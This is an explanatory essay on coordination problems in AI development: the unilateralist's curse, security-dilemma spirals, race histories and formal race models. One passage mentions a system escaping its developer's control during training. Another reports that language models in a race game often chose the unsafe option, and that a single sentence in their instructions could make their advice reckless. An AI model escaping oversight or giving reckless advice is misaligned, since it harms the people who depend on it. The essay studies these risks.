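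To use this method, an actor has to know roughly how many others there are and how large everyone's errors tend to be. Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that people can usually do the calculation. Laboratory evidence also suggests that people correct too little. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) lists average bids from experiments that Holt and Sherman published in 1994, in which a buyer made an offer to a seller. When the winner's curse was present, buyers bid 3.78 on average, although the best bid was about 3. Without it, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the best bid of 2. They could evidently bid well in general but went wrong when they had to work out what winning would imply.

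Actors who reasoned correctly would have no motive to cheat. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, analyses identical actors who share a goal and cannot communicate. If they all follow the best common rule, none can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. This makes the situation much easier than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* adds that acting on one's own impression is generally not an equilibrium for rational altruists, so the curse applies in full only to actors who overlook it. Even rational altruists do much better if they can hold a majority vote.

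### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity". An actor who cares about the common good and could start or block a project alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse across the group. They describe three ways to follow this principle.

The actors can deliberate, sharing their evidence and arguments in the hope of agreeing. This fails if they don't know who the others are, if the information is itself dangerous, or if they still disagree after a full discussion. They can instead adjust their own estimates, as in the calculation above. A third option is to defer, leaving the decision to the group, an existing institution or one chosen member. Deferring doesn't require anyone to change their mind, so it can work where discussion has failed.

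The next table applies these methods to five actors with the same normally distributed errors as before.

| Rule | A harmful project (V* = −1) goes ahead | A good project (V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can start if their own estimate is above 0 | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Anyone can start if their own estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One chosen actor decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
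| All share their estimates and act on the average | 1% | 99% |
| Everybody has to agree | Under 0.1% | 42% |

Majority voting does nearly as well as pooling all the information, and it requires much less of the actors. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen actor decide for the group is far safer than letting each actor decide alone. Bostrom and his co-authors illustrate this with a rule that the tallest person decides, though they don't expect anyone to adopt it. If a real vote is impossible, each actor can imagine how a vote would go and act on the result. This helps only if the optimists realise that they are unusually optimistic.

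Some scientists and journals have shown deference. After some people feared that two studies could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such dangers. American microbiologists had gone further in 1974 with a moratorium on recombinant DNA research.

In AI development, deferring to national law may only move the problem from companies to governments, because the country that judges a technology most favourably is the one most likely to permit it. If ten companies in one country obey its government, they become one actor, but that government can still be the most optimistic in the world.

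The other difficulty is deciding who votes. If only those able to carry out the project vote, the result may lean towards going ahead, because anyone who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. A vote among frontier AI developers would leave out every company that stayed away from the field because its founders considered it too dangerous, as well as the billions of people who would bear the consequences. It is also unclear whether to give a vote to an actor that means to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding such an actor, partly because this would encourage others to accept the outcome, but exclusion wouldn't stop it from going ahead.

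### When anyone can block a good agreement

In the last row of the table, any actor can block the project, so the most pessimistic one decides. Harmful projects almost never happen, but more than half of the good ones are blocked too. Bostrom and his co-authors treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their examples include treaties that need every signature and the veto of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

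An agreement to slow AI development may need everyone's consent. Suppose such an agreement would be good for the world (V* = +1) but works only if every frontier developer joins. Even if all of them want what is best and each judges the agreement correctly 84 percent of the time, the probability that all of them accept it is 42 percent with five developers and 18 percent with ten. No developer needs a formal veto to block the agreement, since refusing to join has the same effect.

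Leaving an agreement is usually easier than joining one. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a model of how agreements form and break up, treats as realistic the case where every party has to sign but any one can withdraw, as under the Paris climate agreement. The exception is an agreement with an outside enforcer, such as a supranational court. Without an enforcer, mutual restraint is vulnerable to both versions of the curse. The developer with the lowest opinion of the agreement can prevent it, and if it comes into force, the developer most optimistic about racing can end it.

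### How well the model fits AI

In the model, the actors judge independently, want the same thing, and attach the same value to the project no matter who carries it out. None of these assumptions is quite true of AI developers.

Developers' judgements are correlated because they read the same research, hire one another's staff and use many of the same tests. If half of the variation in their errors came from such shared sources, the chance that at least one of five developers started a project with V* = −1 would fall from 58 to about 41 percent, roughly the figure for three independent actors. Sharing information also makes their judgements more accurate, which reduces the risk further. But if they all trust a safety test that fails to detect a certain danger, asking more of them for an opinion gives no protection against it.

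Developers also care about more than the common good. Each expects profit, influence or military advantage from going ahead, while others bear part of the danger. This makes the problem worse than in the model. Suppose each of the five developers adds a private benefit of 0.5 to its honest estimate of the project's value to the world. Each now goes ahead 31 percent of the time instead of 16 percent, and the chance that at least one does so rises from 58 to 84 percent. A higher threshold is also no longer self-enforcing, because a developer can gain by ignoring it.

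The least realistic assumption is that it doesn't matter who acts. AI developers often argue that someone will build the technology anyway, so it should be them. Suppose a developer thinks that its own system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, that its rival's has a 20 percent chance, and that whichever comes first decides the outcome. If the developer is sure that the rival will go ahead, then by its own estimate it halves the risk by getting there first. The more it fears a catastrophe, the stronger this reason to hurry becomes. The rival may believe the same thing with the numbers reversed, in which case both will hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

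Fear of disaster may not restrain such a race even if neither side thinks it is safer than the other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) models two rivals in a race where the first to deploy takes nearly everything and a disaster would hit both equally. When each rival compares going first with letting the other go first, the harm from a disaster is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice. This result assumes that the race is already under way. If each side could trust the other to wait, waiting would avoid the disaster, and its size would matter again.

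The principle of conformity gives little guidance to a developer in this position. The developer knows that most others consider the project harmful, but believes that if it holds back, a rival will build a worse version. The principle helps only if that prediction is wrong or if the actors can make it wrong by agreeing to wait. The prediction deserves suspicion because it favors the developer's own interests.

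Publishing an AI model's weights fits the original model better. Any developer with a capable enough AI model can do it alone, nobody can take the weights back, and the danger of misuse depends much more on what the AI model can do than on who published it. The same is true of publishing a method for removing safeguards. In these cases, a developer can follow the advice of Bostrom and his co-authors almost directly and ask why others with similar AI models have kept theirs private. Commercial motives may be part of the answer, so the developer shouldn't treat every closed model as evidence that its owner thought publication was unwise.

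### Actors who want different things

Sometimes the actors agree on the facts and still want different outcomes. The economist Martin Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, studied this problem for geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A free rider leaves others to pay for something that everybody wants. Weitzman calls a country a free driver if it can cheaply impose its preferred amount of cooling on the whole world. If countries prefer the amounts x₁ to xₙ, and nobody can remove particles once they are up, the world gets

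y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

This mirrors Hirshleifer's weakest-link formula, in which the least careful party sets the level of care for all. Here the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature, and every other country gets more cooling than it wants. Adding another country can increase the amount of cooling but never reduce it.

Sharing evidence doesn't solve this, because nobody is mistaken. Weitzman proposes a vote in which increasing the cooling requires three quarters of the votes and reducing it requires only one quarter. Suppose five countries of equal size want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units. Without a vote, the world gets 10. With the vote, an increase from 0 to 1 passes with four votes out of five, but an increase from 1 to 2 fails with three, so the level stays at 1. Weitzman counts each unit of excess as three times as harmful as each unit of shortfall. On that scale, the total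 harm is 15 at a level of 1 and 102 at a level of 10, and in his model the vote always results in the least harmful level. Weitzman himself calls the proposal naive, because countries have very rarely accepted binding international votes.

Some AI developers think the danger is small, and others think it is large but accept it for the benefits. Better evidence could persuade the first group to hold back, but the second would need a rule or an incentive. Frontier AI is expensive, but so is geoengineering in absolute terms. Weitzman cites an estimate of around $8 billion a year to offset this century's projected warming, and a leading AI model also costs billions. AI developers also expect to earn their money back, so the cost deters them less than its size suggests.

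#### Actors who accept or want the harm

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open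 whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His first example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nearly everybody would refrain from using one, but a few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy a city even if doing so badly harmed them. The risk therefore depends on how many people have the weapon. If one person in a million would use it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 63 percent when a million people have it and 0.001 percent when ten do. Sotos estimated from scientific publications that about 180,000 people had the skills to exploit a dangerous genetic technique. Under Sotos's formula, civilisation would have at least an even chance of lasting a century only if each of them had a yearly chance of misusing the technique below about one in 26 million.

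Bostrom distinguishes this from a technology that gives ordinary, powerful actors strong incentives to do something devastating. In 1942 the physicists working on the atomic bomb considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1 percent chance, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted the whole world to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany would go ahead, and they might have tested the bomb for that reason. Two competing governments are enough to create this danger, even though neither wants the disaster.

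AI could create both problems, each with a different set of actors. A race between frontier developers resembles the imagined bomb test, because people who dislike the risk may still have reasons to accept it. Misusing a published model, for example to make biological weapons, resembles the cheap nuclear bomb.

The principle of conformity works only on people who care about the common good, so stopping people who want to cause harm requires a different remedy. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to prevent such disasters would require far more preventive policing and stronger global governance, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone. He presents these as measures a vulnerable world might require and weighs them against reasonable objections to such powers.

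### Has acting alone usually done good?

The strongest evidence against conformity comes from history. *The Unilateralist's Curse* itself includes, in its 2013 version by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, the embarrassing implication that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun. The published version discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of the people with access to them presumably opposed a leak, so Ellsberg would have stayed silent if he had followed an imagined vote among them.

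*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, builds on these concessions. It adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends, loss of funding and punishment, and that a general principle of conformity would add to this pressure and slow progress everywhere. The essay recommends arguing about a project's specific harms instead of relying on a vague rule.

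Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the cases that turned out well better than those that turned out badly. They add that the curse may have done good by offsetting an excessive respect for authority, in which case removing it would have made things worse. But scientists now win prizes for being original and for being first, so that respect for authority may have weakened. The earlier version also suggests that humanity may have been lucky. Many separate decisions to press on with science amounted to one large bet that science would turn out well, and a single bet can succeed even if it was unwise.

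Some of the examples also depend on who counts as part of the group. Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the American public. A reader of the essay objected that the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret were not pursuing the common good, so the model did not apply to them. Another reader suggested that people should think independently but act together. This keeps most of the benefit of dissent, because a group judges better when its members form their own opinions before they vote.

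The historical examples give less support to a developer that starts an AI race. Most of the heroes in the essay defied powerful institutions with little to gain. A developer that starts a race can expect money from investors and perhaps help from its government, so it faces little of the pressure that restrained Galileo. The examples apply better to an employee who reveals that a company is hiding a danger. Conformity within a small group of powerful companies could silence such a person, and the 2013 paper warns that the principle may help already powerful groups coordinate at the expense of everyone else.

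Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that society often handles the problem without anyone noticing. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. Entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people consider worthless, because the bad ones will fail in the market. In such cases an individual can be too optimistic without doing much harm, since others can stop the project later.

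Armstrong expects the curse to matter where these later checks are missing, and he names three such situations: small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He thought future AI would belong to all three, though the AI of 2016 did not. The comparison with drug trials therefore holds for AI only to the extent that someone can still stop a dangerous system after its developer has decided to go ahead. Testing before release can stop a model that is dangerous only in public use, but it comes too late for a system that escapes its developer's control during training, and it cannot end a race that rivals have already joined.

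## How one developer's move draws the others in

When one developer hurries, a race starts only if others respond. Suppose a company releases a model earlier than planned. Its rivals can see the release but not the reasons for it, so they guess what the company intends and what else it has not yet released. If they fear falling behind, they bring their own releases forward. The first company then sees its rivals speeding up and concludes that it was right to hurry. Each company can truthfully say that it was reacting to the others, even if none of them wanted a race.

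### The security dilemma

The same pattern occurs between states. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, described how the steps a state takes to protect itself tend to make other states less safe. A country that buys tanks to deter an invasion also becomes better able to invade its neighbour. The neighbour can't be sure which purpose the tanks serve, so it buys some too. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* calls this the rational foundation of Jervis's "spiral model", in which states that seek only security still end up competing.

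According to Jervis, the dilemma is weaker when defending is easier than attacking, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, bears on both conditions. Two contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, point out that civilian and military AI often work exactly the same way, so a rival would need intrusive inspections to tell them apart. The balance between attack and defence is harder to judge. James Fearon doubts that AI will ever let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike, but Karl Mueller warns that a state might attack early merely because it believes a rival is close to having that ability.

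Attempts to hold a rival back can provoke a response, just as attempts to get ahead can. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a role-playing exercise in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. This ruling is only an informed guess, but the Chinese government could plausibly see such a measure as an act of aggression even if the American government considered it protective.

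### How a mistaken belief can do the work of a threat

The spiral can happen even when every developer reasons correctly. Suppose developer B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that developer A is racing. Suppose also that a racing developer has an 80 percent chance of rushing out a model in a given quarter, while one that isn't racing has a 40 percent chance, perhaps because it wants to please a large customer. If A now rushes out a model, B should raise its estimate to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.28), or 46 percent. A second rushed model raises it to 63 percent. In the stag hunt described earlier, B does better to race once its estimate passes 50 percent, so B speeds up, even though A may only have had demanding customers.

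A then has to interpret B's behaviour, and A has stronger evidence than B had, because B really has sped up. Once A responds, B's belief about A has come true, and nobody can see that it started as a mistake.

The number of developers matters because each has to judge every other one. Two developers make 2 judgements, three make 6, and ten make 90. If each judgement had an independent 1 percent chance of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 2 percent with two developers, 6 percent with three, and 60 percent with ten. Because developers' mistakes are correlated, the real increase would be smaller.

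Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capability the way they count aircraft or missiles, and that tests of it are often wrong, so two governments may honestly disagree about who is ahead. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is the long, uncertain period before human-level AI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage objects in the same collection that speed leads companies to cut corners. Kreps's argument supports openness better than speed, since developers could reveal more about their progress without going faster.

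### The fear of a German bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, mentioned earlier as a possible case of the unilateralist's curse, started work on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one. In early 1939, in Warsaw, he realised that splitting uranium atoms might produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He recalled in a 1985 essay that he first tried to put the idea out of his mind, but chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, and his fear of a German bomb grew. By November he was in Liverpool and had persuaded himself that Britain needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, so he proposed the research to his superior, James Chadwick. The British work later joined the American Manhattan Project, and Rotblat moved to Los Alamos in 1944.

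His fear was reasonable, since Germany did start a uranium project in 1939. In 1942, however, the German authorities concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war. They continued a small effort to build a reactor, which never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. For most of its existence, then, the Manhattan Project had no serious German competitor. Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 that revealed how little the Germans had done.

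Chadwick told Rotblat late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and Rotblat left the project at Christmas. Almost all his colleagues stayed. By then the bomb had other purposes, such as ending the war with Japan, and Rotblat remembered the project's head, General Leslie Groves, saying that its real aim was to subdue the Soviet Union. Learning that Germany was no longer building a bomb was therefore not enough to stop the project, even though fear of a German bomb had started it.

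The secrecy of the work also alerted the Soviet Union. American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission to keep their results from Germany. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the gap in the journals, guessed correctly that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Soviet spies supplied better evidence, so his letter was only one cause of the Soviet bomb program. But his guess shows that a rival can infer a secret project from a halt in publication.

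The comparison with AI is limited. Rotblat's side was at war with the country he feared and could have been defeated if it came second, whereas an AI company that comes second usually just loses customers.

### How rival laboratories began

OpenAI also began partly from fear of what the leading developer might do. Google had bought DeepMind, then one of the most ambitious AI laboratories, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December. The email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, is good evidence of motive because Altman wrote it before there was a company to defend.

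Altman later made a similar argument about China, with less evidence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

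Anthropic in turn was founded by OpenAI researchers who, according to Transformer, were alarmed by how fast the company was moving. So twice in six years, people who feared that a leading laboratory would be careless responded by starting another one. Each new company gave the other developers one more rival to watch. No one can observe whether founding them raised the danger overall, because they also did safety research that might not otherwise exist.

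### ChatGPT and Google's response

OpenAI may have hurried its release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 partly to beat a competitor that was holding its own chatbot back. The New York Times and The Atlantic later reported, from interviews with insiders, that OpenAI's leaders rushed the release partly because they expected a rival to bring out a chatbot first. The Atlantic named Anthropic as the rival. By its own account, Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI's staff didn't think they were starting anything large, and presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview.

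Google had also been holding back its conversational system, LaMDA. In December 2022 its managers told employees that wrong answers could damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Its caution lasted only a few more weeks. The New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red", and then that Google had discussed, in an internal presentation, "recalibrating" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". Bard opened to the public on 21 March, and in April Google merged its two main AI laboratories.

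Parts of this story have been exaggerated. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said that he had not issued a code red himself. Google could already build a chatbot, having worked on language models for years, but ChatGPT affected when and on what terms it released one. The change in how much risk Google accepted matters most for safety, and reporters found evidence of it before anyone knew how the episode would turn out.

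Other companies were close behind. By the end of March 2023, Meta had shared its LLaMA models with researchers, Anthropic had released Claude, and Baidu had presented a Chinese chatbot. All three companies had started work before ChatGPT came out, and the dates alone don't prove that its release sped them up.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A fall in Nvidia's share price a week later made the model famous, and it became easy to credit R1 with decisions it had not caused. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI the same day R1 came out. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later justified the decision by saying that R1 proved Trump right. OpenAI and its partners presented Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, one day after R1's release, too soon for it to be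 a response. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but had announced it in December.

Some smaller reactions are documented. On 27 January Altman called the new competitor invigorating and wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. A few days later he said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August 2025 it published its first open-weight language models since 2019. R1's release also prompted new calls for deregulation in Washington. R1 therefore added to the pressure for speed and looser rules, but none of these reactions is evidence that a company dropped a safety test because of it.

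### An experiment with human players

We can't know what Google would have done in 2022 without ChatGPT, but an experiment can put many people in a similar position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online as rival companies, and 340 of them finished the task. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps and earned more in that round whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

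Only players who finished first, alone or tied, faced the risk from Unsafe play. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing all earnings from the game, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

If each player has to stick to one action for the whole game, the rules imply two thresholds for the maximum risk, p. Two Safe players expect 59 points each. If one of them switches to Unsafe, the switcher expects 121.6 × (1 − p), so switching is better only when p is below about 0.52. Two Unsafe players expect 68 × (1 − p) each. If one of them switches to Safe, the switcher expects 5.4, so switching is better only when p is above about 0.92. Between the thresholds, both playing Safe and both playing Unsafe are stable outcomes, as in a stag hunt.

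These thresholds no longer apply once players can vary their moves. Against someone who always plays Safe, a rival can choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on, and win by half a step at very little risk. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore also modelled a population in which some players copy their rival's last move and successful strategies spread. The table compares both analyses with what people did. The second model's predictions come from a follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026).

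| Maximum risk | Stable outcomes if players cannot vary their moves | Unsafe choices predicted with copying | Unsafe choices by people, from round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both Unsafe | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | Both Safe or both Unsafe | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | Both Safe or both Unsafe | 2% | 56% |

The researchers had predicted that participants would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but participants did not. A separate test of how much risk they liked to take did not predict their choices either. Participants did choose Unsafe more often at 10 percent. The simpler analysis fits this pattern better than the elaborate one because only the 10 percent group was below the lower threshold, but with three groups the fit may be a coincidence.

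The rival's behaviour seemed to matter more than the size of the risk. In a simple comparison, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Falling behind had a weaker effect than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being behind did not make another Unsafe choice more likely.

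Fernández Domingos and Han report that they looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. In the analysis they had planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout, the effect of the rival's last move is smaller and falls just short of statistical significance. The experiment makes it plausible that people respond to a rival's recklessness by being reckless themselves, but a new study would have to confirm it.

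### Language models in the same game

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues, including both of the earlier researchers, gave the game to AI language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for its Claude Opus 5, and from 73 to 83 percent for three Google Gemini models. The rival's last move was the best predictor of human choices and of Claude Sonnet 5's, but it barely helped predict GPT-5-nano's.

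Two OpenAI models also played with three, four or five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of cases respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent, so neither became steadily more reckless as the group grew. Against a single rival, GPT-5.4-nano had chosen Unsafe 54 percent of the time. The increase with a third company may have had other causes, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies, and the study had no matching two-player games for comparison. Pham and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about group size.

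Such models also may not understand the game well. When the researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the game only 22 percent of the time. Changing a model's instructions to say that its company's executive loved risk, instead of avoiding it, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that took advice on competition from an AI system could thus get reckless or cautious advice depending on a sentence in the instructions.

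### What the games leave out

The experiments gave participants one reason for caution that is weaker for real developers, because a setback cost the winner its earnings and harmed nobody else, whereas much of the damage from an AI disaster would fall on outsiders. They also left out things that make caution easier in practice. Real developers can talk to one another and sign agreements, and they may lose customers or face lawsuits after an accident. Participants decided within two minutes for a bonus of a few pounds, and few company boards would set a safety policy under those conditions.

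Players could also see their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk on the screen, which removed the uncertainty that the security dilemma depends on. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a rival who is pulling ahead, but not how they respond to one who only seems to be. The history of the German bomb and of ChatGPT is better evidence on that point, though it consists of a few cases that people remember because a race followed, and it leaves out rumours that rivals ignored.

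### Is the race a story its participants tell?

Several writers think that the race between the United States and China is largely a product of American talk. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, argues that American companies are racing towards AGI while China pursues long-term development. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues more fully that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the stronger claims of a race come almost entirely from the West. It adds that the actual race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States, and that many of those who warn about China benefit from doing so through investments or lighter regulation.

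Transformer gives examples of such gains. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including weaker copyright limits on training data. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, warned that the bill would let China take the lead. The Chinese government's main plan for spreading AI through the economy doesn't mention AGI, and the state has made no concerted effort to pool computing power to build it.

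The evidence about China's aims is mixed. Because debates in Beijing are secret, outsiders have to infer those aims from speeches and rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI is a "strategic technology", and urging officials to master advanced chips. In the same speech, he warned of unprecedented risks. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have also said that they want to build AGI. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes a middle position, that Chinese developers are persistently trying to catch up but the contest has no finish line. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between perhaps five companies and the other between the superpowers.

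The critics' view of companies' motives is well supported, but their case is weaker if they mean that no race could follow. Altman's 2017 claim was unfounded, as was the fear of a German bomb after 1942, but people who believe such claims may act on them, and rivals then have to respond to those actions. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself fears a self-fulfilling prophecy, according to Transformer, and there is a small sign of one. When the White House published its plan in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said that the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that the United States and China were not yet in a race to AGI in 2025, but that some people already seemed to believe they were.

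Even if the government in Beijing wants no race, a Chinese company could still trigger one, as the reaction to DeepSeek suggests.

### Is it the wrong game?

Other critics accept that people are racing but deny that racing serves the racers' interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, says going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing.

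*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay of 2026 by a philosophy teacher, works this out with a formula. Suppose that winning safely is worth W, that a catastrophe costs D, and that if nobody builds superintelligence the value is zero. A side that builds it alone loses control with probability q. It can then expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is worse than waiting if

q > W/(W + D)

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, waiting is better only when q exceeds 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt and a mutual pause is stable.

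*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* responds to two arguments that a pause cannot work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects any treaty to be unstable because a country could gain a permanent advantage by breaking it first. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for superintelligence. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence already amounts to using it, so a side that waited could not retaliate. Ash concludes that waiting makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. By the essay's formula, this is true only for someone who thinks winning would be at least as good as catastrophe would be bad. Some readers of the essay thought this might describe real leaders, who could hope that superintelligence would save them from ageing and death.

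In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Root finds that each side's best policy is to sabotage the other, even though cooperation would bring the highest growth. This result follows from the payoffs assumed in the model, and it can't show that the two governments really have those payoffs. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also at RAND, uses the same game.

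If the critics are right that the situation is a stag hunt, misreading a rival matters more, because each side's choice depends on what it believes about the other. The essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma for the same reason.

The behaviour of AI companies' leaders doesn't show which game they are playing. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. By the formula, each should prefer a mutual pause to building alone if he thinks a catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. Both run companies that are still building more capable AI. We would expect this in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a stag hunt whose players do not trust one another.

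## How each added rival changes speed and safety

The experiments with people had only two players, and those with language models were inconclusive about larger groups. Formal models can show what effect an added rival would have under stated assumptions. In these models, each developer chooses how careful to be, and the modeller varies the number of developers. An added rival makes a catastrophe more likely in most of the models, though for different reasons, and less likely in a few cases.

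### Skill against caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later work builds on. In it, n developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a developer's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' systems pose no danger.

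A developer gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works. Enmity, e, measures how bad a developer thinks it is for a rival to win safely, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The number μ measures how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds 1 point to a developer's score, which outweighs any difference in skill if μ is 0.5, but only small differences if μ is 10.

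Suppose first that nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. This is less strange than it sounds, because a company can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. All developers then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s, and losing to a rival is worth (1 − e)s, so winning instead of losing is worth es. The expected gain is εes/μ.
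- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its system is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(en), or 1 if μ/(en) is larger than 1

In this version of the model, the number of developers affects only the loss from cutting corners, not the reward. Each added rival makes a developer less likely to win, and therefore less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

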